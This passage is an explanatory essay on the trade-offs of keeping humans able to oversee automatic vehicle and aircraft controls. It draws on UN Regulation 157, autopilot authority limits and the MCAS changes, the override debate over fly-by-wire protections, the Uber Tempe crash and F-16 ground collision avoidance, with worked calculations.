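$$v_{\max} = -aT + \sqrt{(aT)^2 + 2aR}.$$

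With *R* = 200 metres and *a* = 4 m/s², the results are:

| Response time | Highest speed | Distance before braking | Braking distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | about 60 km/h | 166 m | 34 m |
| 3 seconds | about 107 km/h | 89 m | 111 m |
| 0.5 seconds | about 137 km/h | 19 m | 181 m |

This is an illustration, not the way in which UN Regulation 157, discussed below, derives its own speed limits.

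If ten seconds is a cautious allowance for the driver and the car itself responds in half a second, relying on the driver lowers the maximum speed by 77 km/h, which is the performance lost to the oversight limit in this example. Even raising the allowance from three seconds to five, to give the driver time to steady the car, lowers the cap from 107 to 89 km/h.

Better sensors can only partly compensate for a driver's slow response. To travel at 130 km/h with a ten-second response time, the car would have to detect an obstacle 524 metres away. Better brakes help even less when the response time is long, because the car covers most of the distance before braking starts. At ten seconds, doubling the braking rate to 8 m/s² raises the cap only from 60 to about 65 km/h.

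The calculation assumes that the car does nothing until the driver responds. If the car can recognise an obstacle and brake for it, it has no reason to wait for the driver, and the relevant *T* is the car's response time. A speed cap based on the driver's response time makes more sense for problems that the car can detect but not handle. If the car fails to detect the problem, it issues no takeover request, and *T* has no upper limit because the driver may be reading. A lower speed would still make a crash less severe, but it wouldn't ensure that the driver prevents it.

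### What UN Regulation 157 requires

Regulation 157 makes the car responsible for driving while it waits for the driver. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which control a car's speed and steering for extended periods without further input. Future Transport-News describes it as the first binding international regulation on Level 3 automation. The version that took effect in January 2023, the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), allows a system to become active only if the driver deliberately switches it on and all of these conditions hold:

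- the driver is in the seat, belted and available to take over;
- the system has passed its self-check and has no fault that affects safe operation;
- the data recorder is working;
- the weather and the road allow the system to operate;
- the road bans pedestrians and cyclists, and has a physical barrier between opposing traffic.

The car must keep checking that the driver is available. At least two signs, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, must each have confirmed this within the last 30 seconds. Otherwise the car warns the driver. If the warning continues for 15 seconds, the car must issue a "transition demand", the regulation's term for a takeover request.

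The timing of a transition demand depends on whether the car has advance information about the event. Before a planned event, such as a motorway exit, the car must issue the demand early enough to stop before the event if the driver never responds. If it holds 130 km/h for ten seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s², it must issue the demand at least 524 metres ahead. The car can locate an exit on a map from much further away, so the driver's response time need not limit its speed here. For an unplanned event, such as roadworks or a load falling from a truck, the car must issue the demand as soon as it detects the event.

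The demand must include a visual signal and either a sound or a vibration. The car must escalate the demand within four seconds, adding a vibration or similar physical warning if the car is still moving. Any built-in display must stop showing the driver's other activities as soon as the demand begins. The system keeps driving during the demand and may slow the car, but it generally may not stop the car unless the situation requires it.

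If the driver does not take over, the car performs a "minimum risk manoeuvre", which brings it to a standstill. It must normally wait at least ten seconds after the demand started, but it may begin at once after a severe failure. The car turns on its hazard lights and aims to brake no harder than 4 m/s², except for very short periods or after a severe failure. It must stop in the safest place it can reach, which may mean changing lanes if it is able to. The driver can interrupt the manoeuvre by taking over. Once the car has stopped, it may not drive off without manual input, and the driver must restart the engine before reactivating the system.

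The car therefore normally waits ten seconds before it begins to stop, but it must still respond to hazards during that time. If a collision is imminent, it must carry out an emergency manoeuvre, braking as hard as necessary or steering away where appropriate. The regulation classes any braking demand above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre.

A driver can override the steering with an input strong and long enough to rule out an accidental knock. The required strength and duration depend partly on whether the driver is looking at the road or mirrors. The driver can also override the speed control by braking harder than the system does. If the driver brakes with no hands on the wheel, the system issues a transition demand instead of switching off, so that the car is not left without anyone steering.

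According to the regulation's introduction, the driver can override the system "at any time", but the detailed rules allow exceptions. The car may weaken or suppress a driver's input if it detects that the input would cause an imminent collision. If the driver tries to switch the system off during an emergency manoeuvre, the car may keep it on until the danger has passed. Like Inagaki's take-off model, these rules let the computer make the final decision when there is too little time for a person to correct a mistake.

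### How the cap rose from 60 to 130 km/h

The original regulation, adopted in June 2020, limited these systems to 60 km/h. That September, Germany proposed raising the limit to 130 km/h at a meeting of the automated vehicles working party of the UN's economic commission for Europe (UNECE). UNECE's *UN R157* (2022) collects the reports of the meetings that followed. Experts from eleven delegations, including China, France, the UK and the European Commission, were "rather supportive". The Swiss expert opposed the increase as counterproductive and said Switzerland was reviewing its traffic rules on the basis of the 60 km/h limit. Japan, Canada and the United States also did not support the proposal, and pointed to the framework document that guided the working party's priorities.

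A special interest group then worked on the technical conditions. In February 2021 the French expert complained that the group had not discussed important details such as braking and the performance of tyres, which owners replace, sometimes with winter tyres. By that autumn it had developed rules on following distances, detection ranges and slowing down when braking or detection is impaired. The working party adopted the amendment in May 2022 and sent it for a vote in June. It took effect on 4 January 2023.

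A manufacturer has to declare a maximum speed that matches the range of the car's sensors, so not every car can be programmed to drive at 130 km/h. To exceed 60 km/h, the car must also be able to change lanes during a minimum risk manoeuvre.

### What the 60 km/h cap was for

None of the meeting reports from 2020 to 2022 explains why the drafters originally chose 60 km/h, but the text of the regulation gives several clues. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2022), a version that still had the lower cap, describes the system as being for "low speed application". Under the regulation, the capability of the sensors and the conditions around the car determine the highest speed at which the system may be active. The car must also stop by itself behind a stationary vehicle.

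Under the 2023 version, a car must detect hazards at least 150 metres ahead to be allowed to drive at 130 km/h. Braking from that speed at 5 m/s², the rate on which the regulation bases its figures, takes 130 metres. The car covers the remaining 20 metres in just over half a second, which is enough time for a computer to respond but not for a driver who has been reading. At 60 km/h the required range is 46 metres, which leaves about 1.1 seconds before the car must brake. A driver who needed ten seconds to take over would travel 167 metres at that speed before braking.

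The amended regulation sets the same ten-second minimum wait at 130 km/h as at 60 km/h, but its requirements for the car's sensing and capabilities change with speed. On a slippery road, the car must also lower its maximum speed to suit its actual braking ability. If the available braking fell from 5 to 2.5 m/s², a car with a 150-metre detection range and a half-second response time would have to slow to about 94 km/h.

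The rule about lane changes relates more closely to the driver's needs, because it matters most when the driver does not respond. In UNECE's *Status report of the ACSF informal group* (2019), the working party agreed that a car could change lanes during a minimum risk manoeuvre. OICA, the carmakers' association, argued for this in its *Analysis of requirements for lane changes in Minimal Risk or Emergency Maneuvers* (2020), but in February 2020 the working party could not agree to allow it without detailed provisions. A month later it ran out of time to review the UK's *Proposal for additional requirements to the ALKS Regulation* (2020) and postponed the discussion until September.

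The early regulation therefore required a car to stay within its lane markings, even when it had to stop because its driver had not responded. Stopping in its lane is fairly safe in a traffic jam but dangerous on a clear motorway, where other vehicles approach quickly from behind. This danger may be one reason for the original speed cap, since the amendment allows higher speeds only for cars that can change lanes as they stop.

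UNECE's *Situations that a B2/ALKS highway system may encounter* examined possible restrictions on the system together with its ability to hand control back to the driver safely, but there is no sign that the drafters calculated the 60 km/h limit from a takeover time. UNECE's *Draft proposal for amendments to Regulation No. 79 to include ACSF* (2016) had already recorded plans for a 130 km/h limit on another category of automated steering.

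Safety engineers outside the drafting group suggested other reasons for a low speed limit. In *Mercedes and Autonomous Driving*, a mailing-list discussion from December 2021, Phil Koopman described the systems as often being a "traffic jam pilot". Another contributor gave two reasons to go slowly that apply even if no driver ever takes over: the car is more likely to have enough time to react to sudden events, and crashes are less severe.

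On this evidence, the first cap was based mainly on what the car could safely do alone, with some allowance for a driver who might not respond. The regulation then allowed higher speeds by requiring the car to do more, not by getting drivers to take over faster.

### What the limits cost drivers

A 60 km/h cap has no effect on a car in a queue moving at 30 km/h. On a clear motorway, its main effect is that drivers who want to go faster have to drive themselves. Suppose a driver travels 100 km, spending 40 minutes in a 20 km queue and another 40 minutes covering the remaining 80 km at 120 km/h. Under the 60 km/h cap, the car could drive itself for half of the journey time but only a fifth of the distance. Raising the cap to 130 km/h could free the driver for the other 40 minutes, but it wouldn't shorten the journey. A driver who used the system throughout under the 60 km/h cap would spend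 80 minutes on the clear stretch instead of 40.

The restriction on roads limits some drivers more than the speed cap does. Someone who commutes on ordinary roads gains nothing from a system that works only on motorways and similar roads, however fast it is allowed to go. But this loss comes partly from the limits of the technology. At up to 60 km/h, the regulation requires the car to avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at walking pace, while at higher speeds the car must only try to reduce the risk of a collision. Letting these cars drive themselves on ordinary roads would therefore take more than a driver who could take over quickly.

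The higher legal limit did not guarantee that drivers could use such systems. In early 2025 Swissinfo reported that the BMW i7 and the Mercedes S-Class could already drive themselves in Germany. Switzerland, which had objected to the faster systems in 2020, was due to allow conditional automation that March. Under the rules described in the Federal Roads Office's *Automated driving*, drivers on motorways no longer have to monitor the car continuously but must remain ready to take over. However, no manufacturer had applied for Swiss approval.

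Manufacturers may eventually avoid Regulation 157 altogether. UNECE's *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026), which the working party sent for a vote in June 2026, would exempt lane keeping systems approved under the separate UN regulation on automated driving systems. Regulation 157 would no longer impose the ten-second wait or the table of speeds and detection ranges on those cars. The demands on the driver, and how long the car had to wait for a response, would depend on the other regulation.

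## Limiting how strongly an automatic control may act

Aircraft designers often limit an autopilot's control authority so that a wrong command has less effect before the pilot can respond. They can't rely on slowing the aircraft to give the pilot more time, as a car can for its driver, because an aeroplane that slows too much will stall.

### How less authority gives the pilot more time

In a conventional aircraft, an autopilot works through servos, motors that move the same linkages as the pilot's controls. A faulty servo may drive a control surface as far as the surface will go, which engineers call a hardover. Designers can restrict a servo in three ways. A torque limit, often a clutch that slips under load, lets the pilot overpower the motor. A travel limit caps how far the servo can move the surface. A speed limit slows the surface, though it may still reach full deflection.

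The time gained follows from simple mechanics. If a hardover gives the aircraft a constant downward acceleration *a*, then after time *t* it has departed from its path by

$$d = \tfrac{1}{2}at^2.$$

Accelerating downward at 1 g, the aircraft is 78 metres below its path after four seconds. At a quarter of that acceleration, it is 20 metres below after four seconds and takes eight seconds to drop 78 metres. In a roll, halving the rate doubles the time to reach a given bank angle.

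The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014), an advisory circular, specifies how long a test pilot should wait before correcting such a failure. It normally allows at least one second for the pilot to recognise a hardover. It then adds a reaction time of three seconds in climb, cruise or descent, and one second in manoeuvring flight or on approach. Below about 80 feet, it assumes that the pilot reacts as soon as they recognise the failure.

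In manoeuvring flight, the aircraft should not bank beyond 60 degrees during the test. If the autopilot fails in a 30-degree turn and the pilot acts two seconds later, the roll rate must average no more than 15 degrees per second over those two seconds to stay within this limit. An autopilot that could roll the aircraft at 30 degrees per second would fail the test unless something other than the pilot stopped the roll sooner.

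Limiting an automatic control's authority makes its failures weaker, but also harder to notice. The FAA's *Improving Flightcrew Awareness during Autopilot Operation*, a 2001 policy statement, describes a 1991 incident in which an airliner's crew discovered that it was banking steeply. The aircraft lost nearly 10,000 feet before they recovered. Investigators found that an autopilot failure could roll the aircraft so slowly that the crew might barely perceive it. Less authority helps only if it adds more to the time available for recovery than to the time the pilot takes to notice the failure.

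A torque limit must also leave the autopilot strong enough to fly in turbulence, and the clutch must keep its setting in service. The policy statement warns that adjusting a clutch incorrectly could be hazardous.

### What US rules require when a pilot intervenes

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Flight guidance system* section, 14 CFR 25.1329, sets the rules for large aeroplanes:

- Each pilot must have a quick disengagement control on the control wheel or its equivalent.
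- Disengaging the autopilot must trigger a visual and an audible warning, distinct from every other cockpit warning.
- In normal conditions, disengagement may cause only a minor disturbance. In rare conditions or after a failure it may cause a larger one, but recovery must not require exceptional skill, alertness or strength.
- The autopilot may not create a potential hazard when the crew applies force to override it.
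- The crew must be able to move the thrust levers against the automatic thrust control without excessive force.

The FAA circular describes one acceptable way to comply. The pilot should be able to reach the disengagement button without changing grip, and pulling a circuit breaker does not count as an alternative. The autopilot should disengage when a pilot pushes or pulls hard enough to show they intend to overpower it, but not when someone bumps the column while getting into a seat. On some aircraft, the threshold is 25 pounds of force (about 111 newtons). The FAA has accepted higher forces for approach and landing, where an accidental disengagement would be more dangerous.

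A manufacturer may instead let the autopilot stay engaged during an override, as long as this creates no hazard, even if the pilot suddenly lets go. The circular singles out automatic trim, which adjusts the aircraft so that nobody has to hold a steady force on the controls. If the pilot pushes the nose down while the autopilot is commanding it up, the trim may run nose-up against the pilot's input. When the autopilot disengages, the aircraft may pitch up violently.

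This conflict contributed to the crash of a China Airlines Airbus A300-600 at Nagoya, Japan, in April 1994. During the approach, the first officer accidentally selected the go-around mode, which makes the aircraft climb away. The pilots pushed the column forward to continue the landing, but in that mode pushing did not disconnect the autopilot, which kept trimming the tail to raise the nose. The pilots could overpower the autopilot at the column, but its automatic trim had a stronger effect on the aircraft. AIN's *FAA issues revised autopilot standards* reports that the aircraft stalled with its trim badly wrong, its engines near maximum thrust and its flaps retracted. The crash killed 264 people.

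The FAA amended the rule in 2006 after further accidents. In 1996, the captain of an American Airlines MD-11 worried that the aircraft would not level off at the right altitude, so he pulled on the column and then disconnected the autopilot. The aircraft pitched up at 2.3 g, injuring four people. In 1999, seven people died aboard a Greek government Falcon 900B after its pitch-feel system failed and the pilot pulled back before disengaging the autopilot. AIN notes that airlines teach pilots never to fly against an engaged autopilot, yet pilots did so in every case the investigators studied. The amended rule therefore requires the aircraft to remain safe even when pilots fly against the autopilot.

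### What limited authority costs a helicopter

Helicopters provide better evidence of how much performance is lost, because engineers have tested how much a weak automatic control can do. Many military helicopters have a stability augmentation system that makes small corrections while the pilot flies. Its actuators can typically command only about 10 per cent of the control travel, which leaves the pilot enough to counter a failure. On one naval helicopter, two channels contribute 5 per cent each. Berger (2011) gives roughly plus or minus 10 per cent for the OH-58D Kiowa Warrior, a US Army scout helicopter.

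That is enough for ordinary flying, but pilots need more help when they cannot see well. The US Army's handling standard then requires "attitude command", in which the stick's position sets the helicopter's angle of tilt and the system holds that angle. The OH-58D did not have attitude command.

Theodore (2014) tested in a simulator what a helicopter's automatic control could achieve with 10 per cent authority. Nine test pilots flew in good visibility and in poor visibility with night-vision goggles. They rated the helicopter on the Cooper-Harper scale, whose best band, Level 1, means the handling is satisfactory without improvement. A system that controlled attitude only briefly after each stick movement was better than one that controlled the rate of rotation, but it did not reach Level 1 in poor visibility. Full attitude command reached the borderline of Level 1, and 10 per cent authority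 was enough for this.

Flight tests gave similar results. *UH-60 Partial Authority Modernized Control Laws for Improved Handling Qualities* (Fujizawa, Tischler and colleagues, 2014) describes new software for the Black Hawk helicopter that used its existing limited actuators. The software reduced pilots' workload in brownout, when dust blown up by the rotor hides the ground, and earned Level 1 ratings on five tasks in simulated poor visibility. Fujizawa (2016) later added a function that holds the helicopter's position, which also earned Level 1 ratings. Some of the original systems' apparent loss of performance therefore came from their software, not from the limit on authority.

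The limit matters more when the pilot makes large movements. Suppose the pilot moves the stick by 15 per cent of its travel to request a new angle, but holding that angle requires only a 3 per cent change at the rotor. The stick's mechanical linkage passes on the full 15 per cent, so the actuator has to subtract 12. It can subtract only 10, and at that point it saturates, meaning it has no movement left for corrections. Kim, Choi and Hyun delay saturation by having a separate trim actuator take over part of the work (*Helicopter Attitude Command Response Type Control System Design using SAS Actuators*). Kim and Choi describe a system in which the stick sends its commands to a computer without moving the linkage, so the actuator has no linkage movement to cancel (*A Study on Fly-By-Wire Helicopter Control Law Design using SAS Actuators*).

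Small demands can also add up until an actuator reaches its limit. The operator's manual for the Apache attack helicopter, *TM 1-1520-238-10*, warns that the actuators may saturate over time during an automatic hover unless the pilot recentres them. Once they saturate, the helicopter stops holding its attitude or position, so the manual tells pilots to monitor the controls at all times.

Level 1 ratings show that a system with 10 per cent authority can meet a fixed standard, but they do not measure the gap between it and a full-authority system. Much of the partial-authority research also covers only hovering and low-speed flight. A full-authority system can change how the helicopter responds to suit the task and the visibility, and it does not saturate as early. The limit therefore reduces performance only slightly in gentle flying near the hover, and probably more in abrupt manoeuvres.

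### When the autopilot runs out of authority

Saturation is more dangerous when the crew does not know about it. The FAA policy statement describes an autopilot flying an aircraft that is slowly collecting ice. The autopilot compensates for the change in handling, so the pilots don't feel it. Eventually the autopilot reaches the limit of its authority and disconnects, leaving the pilots with an aircraft that is out of trim, close to a stall and harder to fly. A fuel imbalance or a failed engine can lead to a similar handover.

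Evans (1999), in *Safety in Avionics*, describes such a case from 1985. A China Airlines Boeing 747SP lost the use of an outboard engine at 41,000 feet, and the autopilot applied left aileron to counter the uneven thrust. The autopilot reached its limits, and once it was off, the aircraft rolled right and fell to 9,000 feet in about two minutes. The crew recovered and landed in San Francisco, but the dive had torn off parts of the tail.

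An autopilot with less authority reaches its limit sooner as ice builds up. If the ice uses up 2 per cent of full authority each minute, an autopilot with full authority lasts 50 minutes and one with half lasts 25. But the pilot then takes over an aircraft that is less far out of trim.

The FAA circular recommends an alert before the autopilot disconnects, a principle it calls "bark before bite". In the icing example, an alert at 80 per cent of full authority would give the crew ten minutes' notice. If an engine failure used up 5 per cent of that authority per second, the same alert would give only four seconds. A useful alert therefore has to account for how quickly the autopilot is approaching its limit.

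Manufacturers and others raised two objections when the FAA proposed such alerts. The first was that pilots might rely on the alerts and monitor the aircraft less. The FAA replied that the alerts supplemented the crew's vigilance and that pilots had already missed the cues in several accidents. The second was that keeping a faulty autopilot engaged while the alert sounded could make the failure worse. The FAA accepted this and allowed immediate disconnection for sudden faults that give no advance sign.

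### Raising authority on the Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had an automatic function called MCAS, which trimmed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. Boeing originally let each activation move the horizontal tail by at most 0.6 degrees. After flight tests it raised the limit to 2.5 degrees for low-speed flight, according to the Indonesian investigators' 2019 report on the crash of Lion Air flight 610.

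The tail moved at about 0.27 degrees per second, so a false activation would have stopped after roughly two seconds under the first limit but could continue for nine under the second. MCAS could also activate again five seconds after the pilots stopped trimming against it, so the limit on each activation did not cap the total movement.

Boeing's safety case relied on pilots recognising and correcting an unwanted activation of MCAS. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in September 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had not reproduced the other warnings that a faulty sensor could set off at the same time. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, crews faced those warnings while MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The two crashes killed 346 people.

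Before the FAA let the 737 MAX return to service in 2020, Boeing limited MCAS's authority so that pilots could always counter it with the control column alone. This restored a limit that allows human oversight. Boeing also changed MCAS to compare two sensors, which made a false activation less likely, and to activate only once per event, which stopped a false activation from recurring.

### Whether pilots may exceed automatic protections

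MCAS acted on a false reading of the danger it was meant to prevent. Designers of fly-by-wire aircraft, in which computers interpret the pilot's commands, face a related choice about whether the pilot may overrule the computers when they act to prevent a stall or overstressing of the aircraft. *Pilot Authority and Aircraft Protections* (Rogers, 1999), a report for the US pilots' union ALPA, compares several designs of the time.

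| Design | At the limit | How the pilot can go further |
|---|---|---|
| Airbus A320 and A330 ("hard" limits) | The computers refuse the command | No single switch removes the protection |
| Boeing 777 ("soft" limits) | The controls get heavier, usually with warnings | Pull harder, or switch off the flight computers |
| Embraer EMB-145 stall protection | A device pushes the nose down | Press a button on the control wheel |
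| Rogers's preferred design | The computers hold the aircraft at the limit | Use an override in an emergency |

Rogers argues that designers cannot foresee every emergency. In Warsaw in 1993, an A320 landed on a wet runway and skimmed over the water. Its computers did not register enough weight on both main wheels, so they treated the aircraft as still airborne and locked out reverse thrust. The pilots could not override the computers, and the aircraft overran the runway. Rogers also mentions a lightning strike that welded two angle sensors in place and produced false stall warnings.

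Airbus answered that hard limits help ordinary pilots more often than they hinder them. John Lauber, then head of its safety office in Washington, told Evans that the aim was to keep aircraft out of situations requiring more than 2.5 g, the load they are designed to withstand in normal service. He said that in the 747SP incident, an Airbus would have descended to maintain its speed before losing control. He also objected to an override button because there were no data on which to base training, and because an extra half g could turn an approaching stall into a real one.

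A calculation shows what each side stands to gain. An aircraft that pulls out of a dive at constant speed *V* and load *n*, starting at an angle γ below the horizon, loses a height of

$$h = \frac{V^2}{g}\ln\left(\frac{n-\cos\gamma}{n-1}\right).$$

An aircraft pulling out of a 30-degree dive at 540 km/h loses about 196 metres of height at 2.5 g and 120 metres at 3.5 g, so the extra load could save an aircraft that would otherwise hit the ground. But a pilot who hesitates for one second loses 75 metres, which cancels almost the whole advantage. Hard limits reduce the reason to hesitate, because the pilot can pull the stick fully back without fear of breaking the aircraft.

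ALPA's own flight tests supported Airbus on this point. Pilots practised avoiding terrain in an A330 and a 777, and reached their target manoeuvre more quickly and consistently in the A330. The 777's soft limits gave no distinct advantage. The pilots still preferred soft limits. Rogers calls this judgement subjective and bases it on emergencies that designers might not foresee.

His preferred design would keep the consistency of hard limits and add an override. The override would help most when a sensor or the designer's assumptions are wrong, but it could do harm if pilots used it needlessly. The flight tests did not measure how often either situation would occur. The same trade-off applies to systems that automatically pull an aircraft away from the ground, since a false warning could trigger a dangerous climb.

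### Automatic steering in cars

UN Regulation 79, which covers steering in road vehicles, sets a similar limit for lane-keeping systems that need an attentive driver. The driver must be able to override the steering with no more than 50 newtons of force, less than half the 25 pounds that disengages some autopilots. In cars, the system also may not command more than 3 m/s² of sideways acceleration.

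The force limit lets almost any driver overpower the system, but the acceleration limit leaves little time to do so. A car with 0.85 metres between its side and the lane marking would cross the line in about three-quarters of a second at 3 m/s², if the acceleration began at once. A driver with both hands on the wheel might resist in time, but one who had let go probably would not. The regulation therefore requires the system to warn drivers who take their hands off the wheel.

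## Delaying automatic emergency action so that a person can act first

Many cars have an automatic brake that comes on only if the driver fails to prevent a collision. The designer has to choose the trigger time, which is how long before the predicted collision the brake starts to act. A brake that triggers late still acts at full strength but has less time to slow the car.

### What a later trigger costs and gains

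Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at speed *v* and begins braking at a constant rate *a*, τ seconds before it would have hit. It has *vτ* metres left, so it reaches the obstacle at

$$v_{\text{impact}} = \sqrt{v^2 - 2av\tau},$$

or stops in time if the expression under the root is zero or less. At 50 km/h, with braking at 7 m/s², a car that starts one second ahead just stops. Starting 0.75 seconds ahead, it hits at 25 km/h, and at 0.5 seconds it hits at 35 km/h. The first quarter-second of delay therefore adds 25 km/h to the impact speed and the next adds only 10. Even a short delay is expensive if the brake would otherwise have stopped the car with nothing to spare.

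An earlier trigger relies on a longer forecast, which is more often wrong. In three seconds, a pedestrian walking towards the road at 1.4 m/s may have stopped at the kerb or walked another four metres. The driver may also have seen the pedestrian and be about to brake or steer. Automatic braking then pre-empts the driver, who may find it as annoying as a false alarm even though the danger was real. Waiting gives the pedestrian time to stop or the driver time to act, but it leaves the system less time to prevent a collision if neither does.

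### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself while an operator supervised from the driver's seat. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, reconstructs the last seconds before the collision from the car's data.

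| Seconds before impact | Speed | What the software did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 mph | Detected the woman by radar and classified her as a vehicle outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 mph | Reclassified her as "other", an unknown and stationary object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | about 45 mph | Classified her as a vehicle, then alternated between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | 44.6 mph | Classified her as a bicycle, at first stationary and then travelling along the next lane |
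| 1.5 | 43.8 mph | Returned to "other", partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 mph | Classified her as a bicycle fully in the car's path, and recognised an emergency |
| 0.2 | 40.5 mph | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |

Each time the software reclassified the woman, it discarded her earlier positions, so it had no record of movement from which to predict that she was crossing. It could predict a crossing away from a crosswalk only for an object that it consistently classified as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

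The operator was streaming a television programme on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before impact and up about one second before. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h), and she braked 0.7 seconds afterwards.

### One second of "action suppression"

Uber's software defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required either of two things:

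- deceleration greater than 7 m/s²;
- jerk, the rate at which deceleration changes, greater than 5 m/s³.

When the software detected an emergency, it withheld braking for one second ("action suppression"). It did not alert the operator at the start of that second.

If the danger remained after one second and the car could still avoid the collision within the two limits, it braked as hard as the limits allowed. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually. It would not brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

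The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the same investigation, gives two reasons for this design. Uber feared that false alarms would make the car perform unnecessary extreme manoeuvres, so the software used the one-second delay to check the hazard and look for another path. Uber also relied on the operator as the main safeguard in an emergency, and the delay gave the operator a chance to take control. The delay was therefore only partly meant to let a person act first. Better detection would have weakened only the first reason, the risk of false alarms.

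The one-second delay began too late to help the operator much. The car was travelling at 43.2 mph with about 22 metres left, and it needed almost 21 metres to stop even at 0.92 g, the braking that police measured at the site. An operator who took half a second to begin braking that hard would still have hit the woman at about 27 mph. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice her and begin responding, but most of that time came before the software recognised an emergency.

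### Estimating what the delay cost

Based on its recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the woman when action suppression began. The table gives its estimated impact speed under different braking rules.

| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Impact speed |
|---|---|
| 7 m/s² immediately | about 18 mph |
| Building at 20 m/s³ to 7 m/s² | about 24 mph |
| Building at 5 m/s³ | about 35 mph |
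| One-second wait, then 7 m/s² immediately | about 37 mph |
| Actual crash | 39 mph |

These estimates assume that the woman remained in the car's path, that the brakes responded without further lag, and that the road offered enough grip. The first three rows also leave out the gentle slowing already under way for a planned turn. At 18 mph, the car has about a fifth of the kinetic energy it has at 39 mph.

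The jerk limit accounts for much of the difference. At 5 m/s³, braking takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², which is longer than the time remaining. Removing only the one-second wait would have changed little. The car could no longer avoid the collision within its limits, so under Uber's rules it would have sounded its alert and begun a gradual slowdown one second earlier. To gain most of the possible benefit, Uber would also have had to permit hard braking when a collision was unavoidable and let the braking build up faster.

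Uber's system switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever the car drove itself. Volvo and Uber feared interference between their radars, and the brake module could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its emergency braking on. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking at 1.4 seconds. If the driver did nothing, the car avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

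Braking earlier explains part of that improvement. If the brakes had slowed the car at 7 m/s² from 1.4 seconds before impact instead of 1.2, the impact speed would have been about 9 mph, half the earlier estimate. Braking also delays the car's arrival, and in Volvo's successful variations the delay gave the woman time to walk clear.

Volvo's simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally and that the pedestrian walked in a straight line at a constant speed. Physical tests give its results some support. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle. A standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

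### Why the delay was not the sole cause

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system, because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It said Uber had contributed through inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and a lack of measures against complacency. It also cited the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

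The braking rules made the operator's inattention more dangerous. The NTSB found that Uber increased the risk of testing on public roads by ruling out emergency braking when a crash was unavoidable and by disabling Volvo's systems without fully replacing them. A few months before the crash, Uber had also stopped putting a second operator in each car. Supervisors rarely reviewed the videos that could have shown operators using their phones.

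Recognising the pedestrian earlier mattered more than what the car did in the final second, because it would have made hard braking unnecessary. In its own simulation, Uber reran the crash data through software from September 2018, which identified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and started braking more than four seconds before it. At 45 mph, that leaves about 80 metres to stop, which requires braking at only about 2.5 m/s².

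By the time Uber resumed road tests in December 2018, it had removed action suppression and allowed emergency braking even when braking could only make a collision less severe. It had also raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³ and kept Volvo's warning and braking systems active. The software now retained an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. Uber also restored the second operator and installed a camera system that sounded a chime if the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds.

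Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing the delay. But it had changed its prediction software at the same time, and it was now testing at no more than 25 mph. At that speed, a car that brakes at 7 m/s² can avoid a collision if it starts braking 0.8 seconds before it would hit, compared with 1.4 seconds at 45 mph. The software can therefore wait longer for better evidence and still stop the car in time. These tests do not show that the delay was unnecessary at higher speeds.

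### Fighter aircraft that recover at the last moment

The F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) also waits before acting. It is meant to prevent crashes in which a pilot flies a controllable aircraft into the ground, perhaps after becoming disoriented or losing consciousness. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital terrain map. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level, pulls up hard at 5 g, and returns control to the pilot once the danger has passed.

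Niedober, Ho and colleagues (2014), in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, describe its three design priorities, in order:

1. Do no harm to the pilot or the aircraft.
2. Do not impede the mission with needless interventions.
3. Avoid a collision with the ground.

*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* ranks preventing nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft. Engineers had learned the importance of this priority from earlier systems. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the F-16 had received six different manual warning systems, with no change in its accident rate. The warnings could not help an incapacitated pilot, and they often came so early that pilots ignored them or switched them off. For example, if an early trigger would prevent 95 per cent of crashes but pilots switched the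 system off on 40 per cent of risky flights, it would prevent only 57 per cent. A later trigger that prevented 85 per cent and always stayed on would prevent more crashes.

To find an acceptable trigger time for automatic recovery, engineers had test pilots fly towards terrain under different conditions and pull up when they reached the limit of their comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety to show whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. The engineers measured nuisance by time, whereas earlier work had measured it by height above the ground. The engineers found that pilots would accept an automatic recovery if it began no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which an aggressive pull-up would clear the ground.

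For example, an aircraft in a 30-degree dive at 720 km/h loses about 134 metres of height during a 5 g pull-up, ignoring the time needed to roll level and build up the load. Starting the pull-up 1.5 seconds later would use another 150 metres, so the automatic recovery should begin between about 134 and 284 metres above the ground. A warning that gives the pilot two seconds to respond has to sound at about 334 metres, which is early enough to be a nuisance. Under this criterion, any warning that allows more than 1.5 seconds will seem premature.

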